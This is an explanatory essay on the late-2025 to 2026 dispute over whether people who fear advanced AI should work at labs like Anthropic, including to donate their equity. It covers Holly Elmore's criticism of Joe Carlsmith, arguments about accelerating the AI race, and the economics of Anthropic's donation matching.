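# The pause advocates' case against working at AI labs, including to donate the money

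## Who objects to working at AI labs, and what they claim

Some campaigners who want governments to halt the development of advanced AI also argue that nobody who fears the technology should take a job at the companies building it, even to give the salary away. In late 2025 this argument became a public quarrel over the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he announced on 3 November that he had left Open Philanthropy, a large charitable grantmaker, to help design Claude's character.

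Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, answered Carlsmith on X with the word "Sellout" and called his explanation "grade A cope". He had conceded in his post that companies like Anthropic have a significant probability of destroying humanity's future. Elmore thought this made his decision worse, because he saw the danger and went anyway. She stood by the charge in *Read "The moral critic of the AI industry"*. By mid-2026 she had turned it into a general rule. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she told the podcaster Liron Shapira, a member of PauseAI US, in his *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*.

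### Labs, the race and effective altruism

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Some of its staff do capabilities work, which makes the models more powerful or useful, and others do safety work, which aims to keep the models from causing serious harm. The labs compete with each other, as do the countries that host them, and each competitor's progress pushes the others to go faster. People on every side call this competition the race. PauseAI's *FAQ* describes it as a "race to the bottom" in which companies sacrifice safety for competitive advantage. PauseAI's campaigners propose a pause, which is an enforced stop to frontier development under an international treaty. It would leave almost all existing AI legal and bar only more powerful general systems, until developers know how to make those provably safe and keep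 them under democratic control.

The dispute is heated in large part because many of the people involved met through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do whatever helps others most. EA has its own funders, career advisers and online forum, and reducing the danger from AI is one of its main causes. One of its older ideas is earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income.

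For years, EA's advisers pointed people towards AI labs, although anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone has an obvious reason to stay away from the firms building it. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, written in 2024 by 80,000 Hours, the movement's best-known career advice organisation, suggests some lab jobs because a lot of important safety, governance and security work happens there. Anthropic has been especially attractive. Even Elmore grants that it does safety research, and she adds that most of its rivals hardly claim to care.

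A commenter posting as calebp gave a fuller list of reasons to work at a lab on the EA Forum in April 2025. A safety-minded employee might steer a lab at a critical moment, do well-funded safety research, learn from the best people in the field, alert governments to wrongdoing, change colleagues' minds, or earn money for "giving to effective charities". calebp thought these benefits were sometimes large enough to be worth considering, but not that they necessarily outweighed the downsides.

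The sums available for giving have since become very large. Lab workers receive much of their pay as shares or share options in their employer. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, and all seven of its co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Anthropic has also matched some of its employees' pledges to charity with its own shares.

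### Elmore's break with effective altruism

Elmore comes from EA, the movement she criticises. She earned a doctorate in evolutionary biology at Harvard, where she was an EA organiser from 2014 to 2020. She then studied wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose main client was Open Philanthropy.

Elmore did not always oppose lab jobs. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) recalled that in 2016 she thought it worth trying to place safety-minded people inside OpenAI, while the company was small and newcomers might still shape its culture. She changed her mind around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. By then the labs had a method that worked and a very valuable product, and she believes EA employees had lost any power to make them do something safe that was bad for business. She says OpenAI's safety teams later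 proved expendable, which confirmed her view.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and polls found that a majority of American adults supported the idea. In the institute's short profile *Holly Elmore*, Elmore says she founded PauseAI US after the letter because nobody was trying the approach she had in mind. She also asked Open Philanthropy about funding work on a pause. By her account, its staff gave nonsensical reasons for refusing, and she now believes they were serving Anthropic's interests. Her evidence for that motive is her memory of the conversations and the personal ties between the two organisations.

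Her break with EA then took place largely on its forum. On 9 April 2025 she published the "selling out" post, in which she told lab employees that they were deluded and should "Wake up and quit". It ended with a score of 2, which is low for a site where readers vote posts up and down. On 13 June 2025 Elmore wrote in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread she opened in 2022, that the movement had "a serious courage problem" in its dealings with AI companies. The attack on Carlsmith followed in November.

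Around the end of 2025 she returned to the forum to raise money and told readers that she no longer considered herself one of them. PauseAI US then had a staff of three and a projected budget of about $440,000, and she hoped to raise $1 million in 2026. In the same appeal, she called working at a lab evil and told readers that they were the hardest people to convince.

Elmore's farewell to the forum was titled *"Influence from within" on AI doesn't work, so bye bye*. The order of her forum comments shows that she posted it after the fundraising appeal, so it dates from late 2025 at the earliest. In it she accused herself of hypocrisy for telling lab employees that they could not change a company from the inside while she was still trying to change EA from the inside. She wrote that she would not be friends with anyone who worked for a lab, but that anyone who wanted help leaving could still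 contact her.

By mid-2026 she had also left San Francisco for Washington. PauseAI US started with protests outside AI companies' offices and now spends more of its effort putting voters in touch with their elected representatives.

### PauseAI US, PauseAI and the other critics

PauseAI US, Elmore's group, is a separate organisation from PauseAI, the global group. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma started the global group in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. For a time the global group listed PauseAI US among its national chapters, but in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Maxime Fournes, the global group's chief executive, call PauseAI US a distinct entity with a different leadership and approach.

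The separation became formal around the start of September 2026. In *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* the global group withdrew its endorsement from Elmore's leadership. It approved of pointing out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character. (Stop AI, a third group with a confusingly similar name, has founders whom Elmore says she threw out of PauseAI because they wanted to break the law.)

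The two groups also differ over lab jobs. PauseAI's FAQ has no rule against them, and mentions the labs' engineers, with their "million-dollar paychecks", only to argue that a pause is feasible because building advanced AI requires many such people. That premise could support a boycott, but the FAQ does not argue for one. PauseAI's *Take action* advises people who work in AI, "Don't work towards superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than humans. This advice concerns what a person builds, regardless of employer, whereas Elmore's rule covers everyone on a lab's payroll, including safety researchers.

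Some of Elmore's sympathisers think certain lab jobs are acceptable. In the discussion of the disendorsement, one commenter who found her words resonant still thought a lab job could be reasonable for someone who works almost entirely on safety, or who has made a detailed public commitment about how to use the position.

Other critics have reached similar conclusions independently. Remmelt Ellen, who has written a long and highly critical history of Anthropic's founders, also complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board advertised posts that help labs grow commercially. The organisation removed one of the listings he had flagged and kept most of the rest. Mikhail Samin argues that Anthropic does not deserve the trust that safety-minded people place in it. After attending Elmore's protest at OpenAI in February 2024, he also publicly accused the organisers of misleading people about the company's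 work with the Pentagon. Neither man appears among the leaders and chapter heads whom PauseAI has listed. In *Do you work at an AI lab?*, another call for lab staff to quit, a participant suggested that they could instead strike until their employers dropped capabilities research in favour of safety.

### Three separate claims

These critics make three claims about lab jobs, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the other two.

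**Lab work speeds up the race.** On this view, each capable recruit helps a lab build stronger models sooner, and rivals then rush to catch up. Elmore has made part of this argument explicitly. She has told lab workers that each of them is probably "a henchman for a supervillain megaproject", and has warned that technical safety findings are more likely to help capabilities than safety. She also rejects the usual reply that someone worse would build the technology if they didn't. She calls this "the Anthropic defense" and objects that people invent whatever alternative history suits them.

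Yet Elmore does not claim that the labs would slow down if her readers resigned. When a forum user named Jason asked what would happen if every effective altruist at the labs left at once, she replied that "almost nothing would change at the labs". Another user asked why, then, the companies pay these people so much. A third, Will Aldred, suggested she meant only that these employees do not make the labs safer, and that they might still be helping to build lucrative products. Aldred's interpretation, which Elmore did not offer in her reply, would make her answer consistent with the claim that working at the labs speeds them up. But she had also said that the companies would pursue their own agenda with or without particular people in those roles, which makes it hard to see how one more recruit could speed them up by much.

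**Donating the money does not excuse the work.** Elmore appears never to have made this argument explicitly, but it follows from her general statements, which allow no exceptions. She wrote on X, "It's wrong to work for the AI companies," and the title of her April 2025 post includes the word "Period." When calebp listed charitable giving among the reasons to take a lab job, she asked what the downsides were and did not address giving.

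Elmore's closest remarks on working at a lab to donate the money are about investors. Asked on the forum whether an ordinary person's investment in a frontier lab was similarly bad, she called it hazardous because it ties the company's success to one's own. She later told Shapira, who owns shares in Google, that it was "morally corrupting to be invested in the bad future in some way". Her objection seems to apply to an employee who plans to give away Anthropic equity, since the gift grows with the company's valuation, though this is an inference from her remarks. She mentions that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among the first hundred people to sign a well-known EA giving pledge, but she cites this as evidence of the company's closeness to the movement and gives him no credit for it.

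**Closeness to Anthropic blunts criticism.** Elmore states this claim most plainly and ranks it highest. In April 2025 she wrote that the "real harm" of lab jobs is that they keep effective altruists, including those outside the labs, from speaking out about the danger. According to her, some have signed non-disclosure agreements, while others hope to work at a lab one day, want to keep cooperating with people who do, or defer to friends who think well of Anthropic. In another forum comment, she called the movement's AI safety wing "a talent program for Anthropic".

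Some of the ties Elmore points to are documented. Fortune (2025) confirmed that Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had joined the company's technical staff that January. Karnofsky had earlier led Open Philanthropy. It is much harder to establish how such ties affect people's willingness to criticise, and nobody in this dispute has measured it. Elmore acknowledged under her April post that she had left out "a lot of evidence listing and dot-connecting".

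She also believes that many people who hold equity in Anthropic or OpenAI are, at some level, hoping that their company wins. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, has spoken about that incentive. He resigned over safety in September 2026, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

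## Does one more lab worker speed up the race?

A single recruit speeds up the race only if several things happen in turn. The recruit's skill, or sometimes reputation, has to make the lab's next model arrive sooner or sell better. Investors then put in more money, and rivals push harder to catch up, which leaves researchers and governments less time to learn how to keep the next models safe. But if the lab would otherwise have hired somebody almost as good, the recruit adds only the difference between the two, which effective altruists discuss as replaceability. The lab may also be short of chips rather than people, or its rivals may already be going as fast as they can.

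Capabilities staff fit this chain easily, since they are paid to produce better models. The case against safety staff is that their work makes models easier to sell. Remmelt Ellen's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others published the method in 2017, and Amodei wanted to apply it to language models as safety research. Ellen argues that it also made those models presentable enough to become products.

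In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin tells people to do alignment work at Anthropic "if you must", but not capabilities work. He thinks dozens of its staff do capabilities work because they believe the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, and would refuse to do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* objects to the safety jobs as well.

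The effect of reputation is harder to trace. One reader in that discussion asked whether 80,000 Hours lends the labs credibility by recommending jobs there. Elmore told Shapira that hiring Carlsmith, whom effective altruists loved, reassured Anthropic's existing staff that they had chosen well. She gave no evidence for this interpretation.

### What Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI

The best evidence that a few people can speed up the race comes from history. Ellen's September 2025 account of Anthropic's founders draws heavily on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. The account begins at OpenAI, where Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. Some colleagues wanted to scale up gradually, but Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a project using a few dozen chips was large.

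In January 2020 Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, who all later went to Anthropic, published a paper on scaling laws. Scaling laws describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Ellen complains that publishing the paper drew competitors' attention to scaling. After GPT-3 came out, DeepMind moved resources into large language models, and researchers at Google and Meta pressed for more. In 2021 Amodei's group started a competitor, Anthropic.

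Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. But by April 2023, it was telling investors that it would spend a billion dollars on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Ellen grants that Anthropic's later releases were not major advances on the state of the art. He also grants that it has been less reckless than OpenAI, but he doesn't think that is good enough.

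Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years, and he credits Amodei's circle with removing most of the obstacles. He offers no calculation. He also writes that his post is not a balanced analysis, because he wanted to counter the arguments Anthropic's staff already make.

He responds in more detail to the claim that somebody else would have done it anyway. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, but Jeff Dean, its head of AI research, could not persuade executives to invest heavily in it even after GPT-3. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have received a billion dollars for something so expensive and vaguely defined. On this evidence, large-scale training was far from inevitable in 2019.

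Christiano has defended the early scaling on other grounds, arguing that if AI had developed more slowly, chips would have kept improving and a later developer could have scaled up much more abruptly. He guesses that avoiding this was worth more than all the extra safety research a slower pace would have allowed. Ellen replies that heavy use of chips also creates demand for more, so chipmakers expand and the supposed surplus keeps growing.

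Ellen's history supports the acceleration claim for a handful of people who chose a direction that few others would fund. It is much weaker evidence about somebody who joins a lab now. By the same account, Google, Meta and the Chinese companies all began spending heavily once ChatGPT showed there was a market, so a recruit today joins a race in which many companies already compete.

### What would happen if the worried people left

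Holden Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, thinks that people who call lab jobs unethical have misunderstood the race. In July 2025 he told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he believes too many companies want to race, whereas the critics assume that every company would like to slow down and is racing only because the others are. If the critics were right, he would agree that each racer was part of the problem, like each person who drops litter. But in his view, some people at these companies don't believe in the danger, and others may not care about it. He expects that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting.

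Karnofsky then imagined that everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies. He expected this to cause "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down". He would welcome the slower pace in itself, but thinks the world would be worse off overall because the labs would lose their most careful people.

Karnofsky is not a neutral source, since he has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his marriage to its president. But his estimate is close to that of Elmore, who wrote that almost nothing would change at the labs if every effective altruist left. If all of them together affect the pace only slightly, a typical one affects it very little. Karnofsky does accept that safety-minded people who do capabilities work make AI arrive a little sooner.

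These are guesses about whole groups, and some individuals surely matter more than others. A commenter on Samin's post argued that money and hardware had never been enough, and that the field had also needed a series of ideas, including those in a 2006 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues on training deep networks and the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. If progress still depends on such ideas, a rare researcher could speed up the race far more than an average one, though it would be hard to know in advance who that researcher was.

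Another commenter in the thread argued that Anthropic as a whole is replaceable. Investors want to pay for AI research and researchers want to be paid for it, so without Anthropic the money would have gone through OpenAI, DeepMind or Meta. On this view, Anthropic is "just the middleman", and at least it sends some of the money to safety.

### The argument from the spending ratio

The same commenter offered a calculation in defence of labs that do both kinds of work. The commenter put the world's spending at $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on capabilities. If a company raised these totals to $1 billion and $210 billion, safety spending would grow tenfold and capabilities spending by 5%. The commenter thought it very unlikely that humanity would survive at the original spending levels but die at the new ones.

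The figures are rough. The argument is also much stronger for a safety researcher than for a capabilities engineer, who adds only to the larger of the two fields. An engineer would have to show that their work enables the lab to do safety research that nobody would otherwise do.

The commenter who had stressed ideas rejected the calculation even for safety staff. They argued that alignment, the problem of making AI systems want what people want, might require a long series of insights, each depending on the one before, and that extra money does little to speed this up. They said that capabilities researchers had produced a recognised breakthrough every few years while alignment researchers had produced none, and that most people working on alignment had no credible plan for keeping their findings from helping capabilities.

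The first commenter answered that 22 years without success did not show that the next year's work was useless. Their more basic disagreement was over how humanity might be saved. The sceptic thought that if it happened at all, it would be because a government or coalition shut down AI research, and so valued time above everything else. Many pause advocates reason similarly. If safety will come mainly from a ban, even a small speed-up is a real loss, and more safety research inside labs does little to make up for it.

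One commenter on *Opinionated take on EA and AI Safety* says that people who choose safety jobs at Anthropic are probably more optimistic about how hard AI safety is, and that they believe nobody can make progress on it without studying the most advanced models. Anyone who holds both views has a good reason to work at a lab that has those models.

### Carlsmith's case for joining

Carlsmith has given the fullest defence of taking a lab job. He thinks Anthropic is good for the world in expectation. A frontier lab can do several useful things better than outsiders can: study alignment on the newest models and publish the results, demonstrate alarming model behaviour, set an example for the industry, and argue for regulation or a pause with unusual authority. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that they outweigh its contribution to the race. He also likes the present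 landscape less when he imagines it without Anthropic.

He qualifies this heavily. He says a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company didn't exist, and he accepts that Anthropic may have drawn too many safety researchers into one place. He also admits that its researchers helped accelerate capabilities in the past, citing Amodei's work on the early GPT models. He and Ellen agree on that part of the history. He is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm.

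Carlsmith's decision does not depend entirely on that judgement, because he thinks a job at a harmful company can still be right. In a footnote he calls a worker, to a first approximation, a multiplier of whatever the institution is already doing. Someone who joins a harmful institution should therefore expect to do harm, unless their own work pushes hard enough in a better direction. He names Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who work on safety at Anthropic, as people whose jobs seem right to him. He intends his own work on Claude's character to be another exception.

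He also considers the moral argument that each company should do what it wants all companies to do, which would mean stopping. He rejects it for much the same reason as Karnofsky. Some competitors say they will keep going whatever anyone else does, so if Anthropic held back, it would not be following a policy that they shared.

He concedes more than the double-digit risk to humanity's future that Elmore seized on. In his view, no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and the best available plan is to get lucky or to have weaker AIs solve the problem. He doesn't think medical or economic benefits justify the risk, and he thinks a wiser world would forbid every company, including Anthropic, to take it. The only justification he finds viable is that somebody else may build superintelligence anyway.

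### The "Anthropic defense"

Elmore objects to exactly that justification. She told Shapira that she named the "Anthropic defense" after the Nuremberg defence, in which Nazi officials pleaded that they had followed orders. Lab workers, in her view, instead plead a convenient counterfactual about what would have happened without them. Her example was people who say China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then discussed working together on guardrails, she said, Anthropic did not seize the chance to pause.

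Her suspicion has some basis. Carlsmith himself warns that people can use "other people will build it anyways" as cover for wanting to be part of the action. Ellen's history also describes safety-minded researchers who once told themselves that scaling was inevitable, and the evidence suggests they were wrong. Carlsmith doesn't work through his comparison of a world with Anthropic and a world without it, so a sceptical reader has little to check.

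But critics of lab work also have to rely on counterfactuals, because saying that a recruit speeds up the race means that it would be slower without them. Elmore's objection is a reason for people to distrust convenient counterfactuals, including their own, but it doesn't show which counterfactual is correct.

Greg Colbourn, a commenter on the EA Forum, wrote that Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. The philosopher Richard Y Chappell, who was inclined to agree with Carlsmith, replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the objections and answers differently. In a later comment, on 5 November 2025, Colbourn complained that Carlsmith had ignored an obvious option, opposing the company. He suggested that Carlsmith could work for an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator, and might be very good at it.

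Carlsmith did discuss working from outside to restrain AI development. He agreed that restraint was extremely important, but thought people should also learn how to make AI safe, partly because many kinds of pause only buy time for that research. He added that insiders could promote restraint too. He said he would leave out the details of how his own work at Anthropic compared with campaigning, and he did not explain why he would do more good there. Colbourn's question therefore remains open, and it matters more to the decision than whether Carlsmith's work would bring Claude's arrival forward by a few hours.

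### Whether insiders hold the lab back

Much of the case for joining depends on safety-minded staff making Anthropic behave better. Carlsmith is wary of relying on this where good behaviour would badly hurt the company's business. An obvious test is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary rules on the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable.

Carlsmith mentions critics' complaint that Anthropic trained models in a more dangerous category before defining the warning-sign tests it had promised. Critics also say that it weakened its security rules so that they no longer covered theft by employees with access to the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Carlsmith had not studied either change in detail and thought both might be reasonable, but he still took them as a sign that voluntary policies can guarantee little as competition intensifies.

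Elmore is much harsher. She told Shapira that Anthropic had dropped its commitments twice and that the third version largely gave up on the idea. She said Hubinger was very involved in writing the first version and had once argued to her that conditional commitments like these were the way to make AI safe. She finds it telling that he still works at Anthropic.

The charge that insiders changed nothing is too strong. Anthropic held back its first model in 2022, and Carlsmith regards that period's restraint as genuine and costly. The restraint ended when the company decided to compete at the frontier. Elmore suspects that Anthropic sometimes acts to appease its staff, for instance when it says something about a pause. She means this as a criticism, but if she is right, the staff have some power over the company. Shapira suggested that prospective employees could use this power by agreeing together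 on conditions for joining.

They might not use that power to stop. Karnofsky, in remarks that a reader quoted to Carlsmith on LessWrong, said he would want no part of an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In a less clear case, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments and other companies to act, or they would laugh and carry on. He expects most rivals to carry on, so this condition would be hard to meet. He was giving his personal opinion, not company policy.

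### If faster AI saves lives

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, disputes the assumption, shared by everyone so far, that speeding up the race is bad. He expects advanced AI to bring rapid medical progress, so a delay would mean the deaths of people who would otherwise have been cured. He sets aside arguments about the distant future because he thinks nobody can predict it, and because AIs that destroyed humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own. He therefore weighs only the benefits and risks to the eight billion people alive now.

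Barnett would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a decade's delay for one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people whom faster progress might have saved would die in the meantime. His arithmetic holds on those terms, since a one-point cut would save 80 million of eight billion lives in expectation. But the answer depends heavily on the size of the risk. If a decade's pause removed a ten-point risk, the minimum implied by Carlsmith's "double-digit", it would save 800 million lives in expectation, not far short of the number Barnett says would be lost to the delay. Barnett thinks that the risk is very low and that a pause would barely reduce it, because technologies such as aeroplanes and anaesthesia became safer through use. A commenter called titotal objected that people find it harder to adapt when change comes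 very fast.

A commenter on *Opinionated take on EA and AI Safety*, apparently Barnett again, applies this reasoning to lab staff. He opposes shaming them and praises Anthropic for pursuing speed and safety together. The student who started the discussion asked who gave AI labs the right to risk eight billion lives. The commenter replied that he judged actions by their consequences and gave little weight to questions of rights. Carlsmith, who took the job, is closer to the student, since he thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

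## Can donations make up for the work?

Someone who fears AI could accept that a lab job does some harm, take it anyway and donate the pay. At Anthropic, the sums are now large enough to make this a serious argument. But most of the wealth is in shares, and turning shares into donations takes several steps and often several years.

### From shares to charity

New employees receive shares, or options to buy shares at a fixed price, which vest (become theirs) gradually as they stay at the company. While Anthropic was private, its staff could sell in bulk only when the company arranged a sale. The February 2026 sale, for up to $6 billion, came less than two weeks after a funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion, according to Transformer. Employees who want to give can put shares into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that lets them take a tax deduction immediately and choose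 the final recipients later.

Anthropic then adds its own shares to those employees pledge. Drake Thomas, who is on the company's pretraining team according to his LessWrong profile, outlined the match in the comments on Carlsmith's post. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by relatively early employees, on up to 50% of their equity, and one for each share pledged by later employees, on up to 25%. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that company documents from the stock market listing give the same two rates, and that about half the staff take part. Early staff kept the better rate when Anthropic cut it for newcomers, as the EA Forum user akrolsmir learned after raising the question in *akrolsmir's shortform*.

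The difference between the two rates is large. Suppose an early employee and a later one each own $4 million of shares. The early employee pledges half, or $2 million, and Anthropic adds $6 million, so $8 million goes to charity. The later employee pledges a quarter, or $1 million, and Anthropic adds another $1 million, so $2 million goes to charity. Each can give away the rest of their shares, but without a match. Anyone deciding whether to join Anthropic today should expect the later employee's terms.

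### How much money, and how firmly promised

Anthropic's value has roughly quadrupled since February. It listed on the stock market in November 2026 at about $1.5 trillion. According to Canelakes, TechCrunch estimated that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, and that the match would add another $53 billion at $95 a share. These figures imply that around two-thirds of the pledged stock earns the 3:1 rate, so most of this money comes from people who joined early. Earlier, when Anthropic was rumoured to be raising money at a $60 billion valuation, akrolsmir made a deliberately cautious estimate of $360 million a year if every pledge earned 3:1.

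TechCrunch put Anthropic's charitable commitments at $156 billion because it included a fund to which the company has given 5% of its shares. The fund's money does not depend on any employee's pledge, so a worker can't count it as a reason for taking the job.

The co-founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer valued this pledge at about $38 billion early in the year. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used the last private share price to calculate that it was worth close to $80 billion by October. At the listing price, it was worth $112 billion. The pledge is not legally binding. In its filing for the listing, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

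Thomas has gone further and made a legally binding pledge of half his equity to American tax-exempt charities, the most the match would cover. He also expects to donate most of the rest, but that isn't binding. Even a binding pledge leaves open which charities will benefit and when, since the law sets no yearly minimum for payments out of a donor-advised fund.

Little of the money has reached charities so far. One LessWrong commenter, relying partly on private information, reported that staff sold about $5 billion of shares for themselves in a recent company sale, while a cap limited sales from their charitable accounts to $250 million. Thomas believes many colleagues used the proceeds of earlier sales to buy more shares through their options, hoping to give more later. Following the listing, most employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may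 have to wait until November.

The record of earlier wealthy donors gives some reason to doubt that the money will be donated. In AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks AI's new donors may feel more urgency than earlier ones. David Callahan, editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give modestly at first because they are busy, but he still expects Anthropic's founders to follow through.

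### The older case for taking a harmful job

Effective altruists were debating whether donations could justify a morally dubious job long before Anthropic existed. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made the best-known case that they could in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He typically used the example of banking. If an altruist turns down a banking job, he argued, somebody else takes it and does much the same harm, but probably gives little to charity. Taking the job therefore increases donations a lot while adding little harm. A charity job usually attracts other good applicants, who would do nearly as much good in it as the altruist would.

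80,000 Hours soon became more cautious about both parts of this argument. In 2015 MacAskill wrote that the organisation thought only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term. That year his co-founder Benjamin Todd argued that it had overemphasised replaceability. He pointed out that a larger supply of skilled people lets employers hire more of them, so an extra applicant does not simply displace another, and that a person who loses one job takes another.

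In *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job in order to do more good?* (2017), Todd and MacAskill then concluded that it is almost always a mistake to take a job whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm. They argued that people can easily underestimate the harm, and that there is usually another good option that doesn't involve it. Their warning looked wiser after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the most famous person earning to give, and his fraud hurt charities that had relied on his promised grants.

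In 2024, 80,000 Hours suggested some lab jobs because people could do useful work in them. A capabilities engineer who plans to donate the salary can still use MacAskill's 2014 argument, but the later advice supports that choice only if the work itself does little harm.

### What a donor would have to show

A worker who defends the job by its donations has to show that the extra giving does more good than the extra acceleration does harm. Both have to be measured against what a replacement would have done, so the worker can't claim credit for money the replacement would have given anyway.

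If the later employee who directs $2 million had not taken the job, their replacement might have given something too, since about half of Anthropic's staff take part in the match. If the average replacement would have directed $1 million, the employee's extra giving is $1 million. At around $5,000 per life saved, a common rough figure for the best malaria charities, that would save about 200 people.

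If delaying advanced AI by a year would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, the delay would save 80 million lives in expectation, or about 9,000 per hour. The employee's donations would then make up for the work only if hiring the employee instead of the replacement brings advanced AI forward by less than about 80 seconds. If a year's delay would cut the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the limit rises to a little over two hours. Barnett thinks faster AI saves lives on balance, so in his view there may be no harm to make up for.

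The risk numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how far one employee speeds up AI. But the calculation shows that the disagreement comes from people's estimates of the value of delay. These differ by a factor of a hundred or more, much more than donations differ between a generous employee and a stingy one. The calculation also assumes that the money goes to global health. A donation that reduced the risk from AI could be worth far more, and $2 million would cover PauseAI US's recent projected budget for about four and a half years.

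Carlsmith is more favourable to the donors. He guesses that many effective altruists should be glad, on balance, that various Anthropic employees accepted equity, though he says this depends on how much the employees give and where. His claim is narrower than MacAskill's, since it concerns what people already at the company should do with their pay. A safety researcher whose work is useful anyway can treat the donations as a bonus, but someone who takes a harmful job only for the money needs them to make up for all the harm.

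The defence works best for people who are easy to replace in the job but much more generous than whoever would replace them. Elmore has remarked that almost nothing would change at the labs if every effective altruist left. This supports their case, because it implies that they speed up the labs' work very little. But it also makes the defence hard to combine with another common reason for joining, that a careful employee can change what the lab does, because someone who is easy to replace probably can't.

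High pay is a reason to doubt that lab staff are easy to replace. A commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. Companies rarely pay that much when the next applicant would do nearly as well. The initial offer is a better guide to how scarce their skills are than the wealth they eventually accumulate, since an early employee's shares may be worth millions mainly because the company's value rose after they joined.

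Timing also counts against the donors, because their work speeds up AI now, while most of the money will arrive in 2027 or later. One commenter told Anthropic's staff that there was no point in being a rich philanthropist if the world ended before they spent the money. Each dollar may also do less if it is given later. Jeff Kaufman, who leads a project to detect new pathogens, reasoned in December 2025 that money given before the wave of donations from Anthropic's staff would be worth more than money given during it. In his example, $100,000 adds 9% to a charity's budget this year, when it expects about $1 million, but only 1% next year, when it expects $10 million.

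The size of the gift also depends on how well Anthropic does in the AI race. When its share price dropped from about $95 to under $88 within days of the listing, the estimated value of its charitable commitments fell by $12 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that its central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. An employee's donations are therefore likely to be largest if Anthropic succeeds at what pause advocates most want to prevent.

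### Equity and the employee's judgement

Even an employee whose donations outweigh the harm has a conflict of interest while holding the shares, because a decision that makes AI safer may also make the employee poorer. Adam Scholl, a regular commenter on LessWrong and the EA Forum, has pressed several people about this. In *All of Adam_Scholl's Comments + Replies*, he guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money from an AI pause, and asked him whether he would convert any equity to cash. Karnofsky replied that his wife was not planning to sell all of her stake, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights.

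When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, Scholl put the question to him. In his new role, Carlsmith might one day conclude that further training or release of Claude was unsafe. Scholl thought one of the most basic precautions for such a job was making sure that reaching this conclusion would not cost him a fortune.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. He still planned to accept them for now, partly because of what he could donate. He also listed security, freedom to change careers, money for his own projects, help for his family and the possibility of having children, and acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He had already promised to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to have the shares lose their value. None of his equity had vested, and he said he might give it up later.

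He was also unsure what general rule would be best. If only safety staff gave up their shares, he wrote, their pay would fall far below that of capabilities staff, and strong researchers who care about money would choose capabilities work. Paying everyone in cash would avoid this problem, but the company would have to decide to do it. Fore (2026) wrote in August that Dario Amodei, one of the company's leaders, had reportedly expressed concern about AI workers putting money before the mission.

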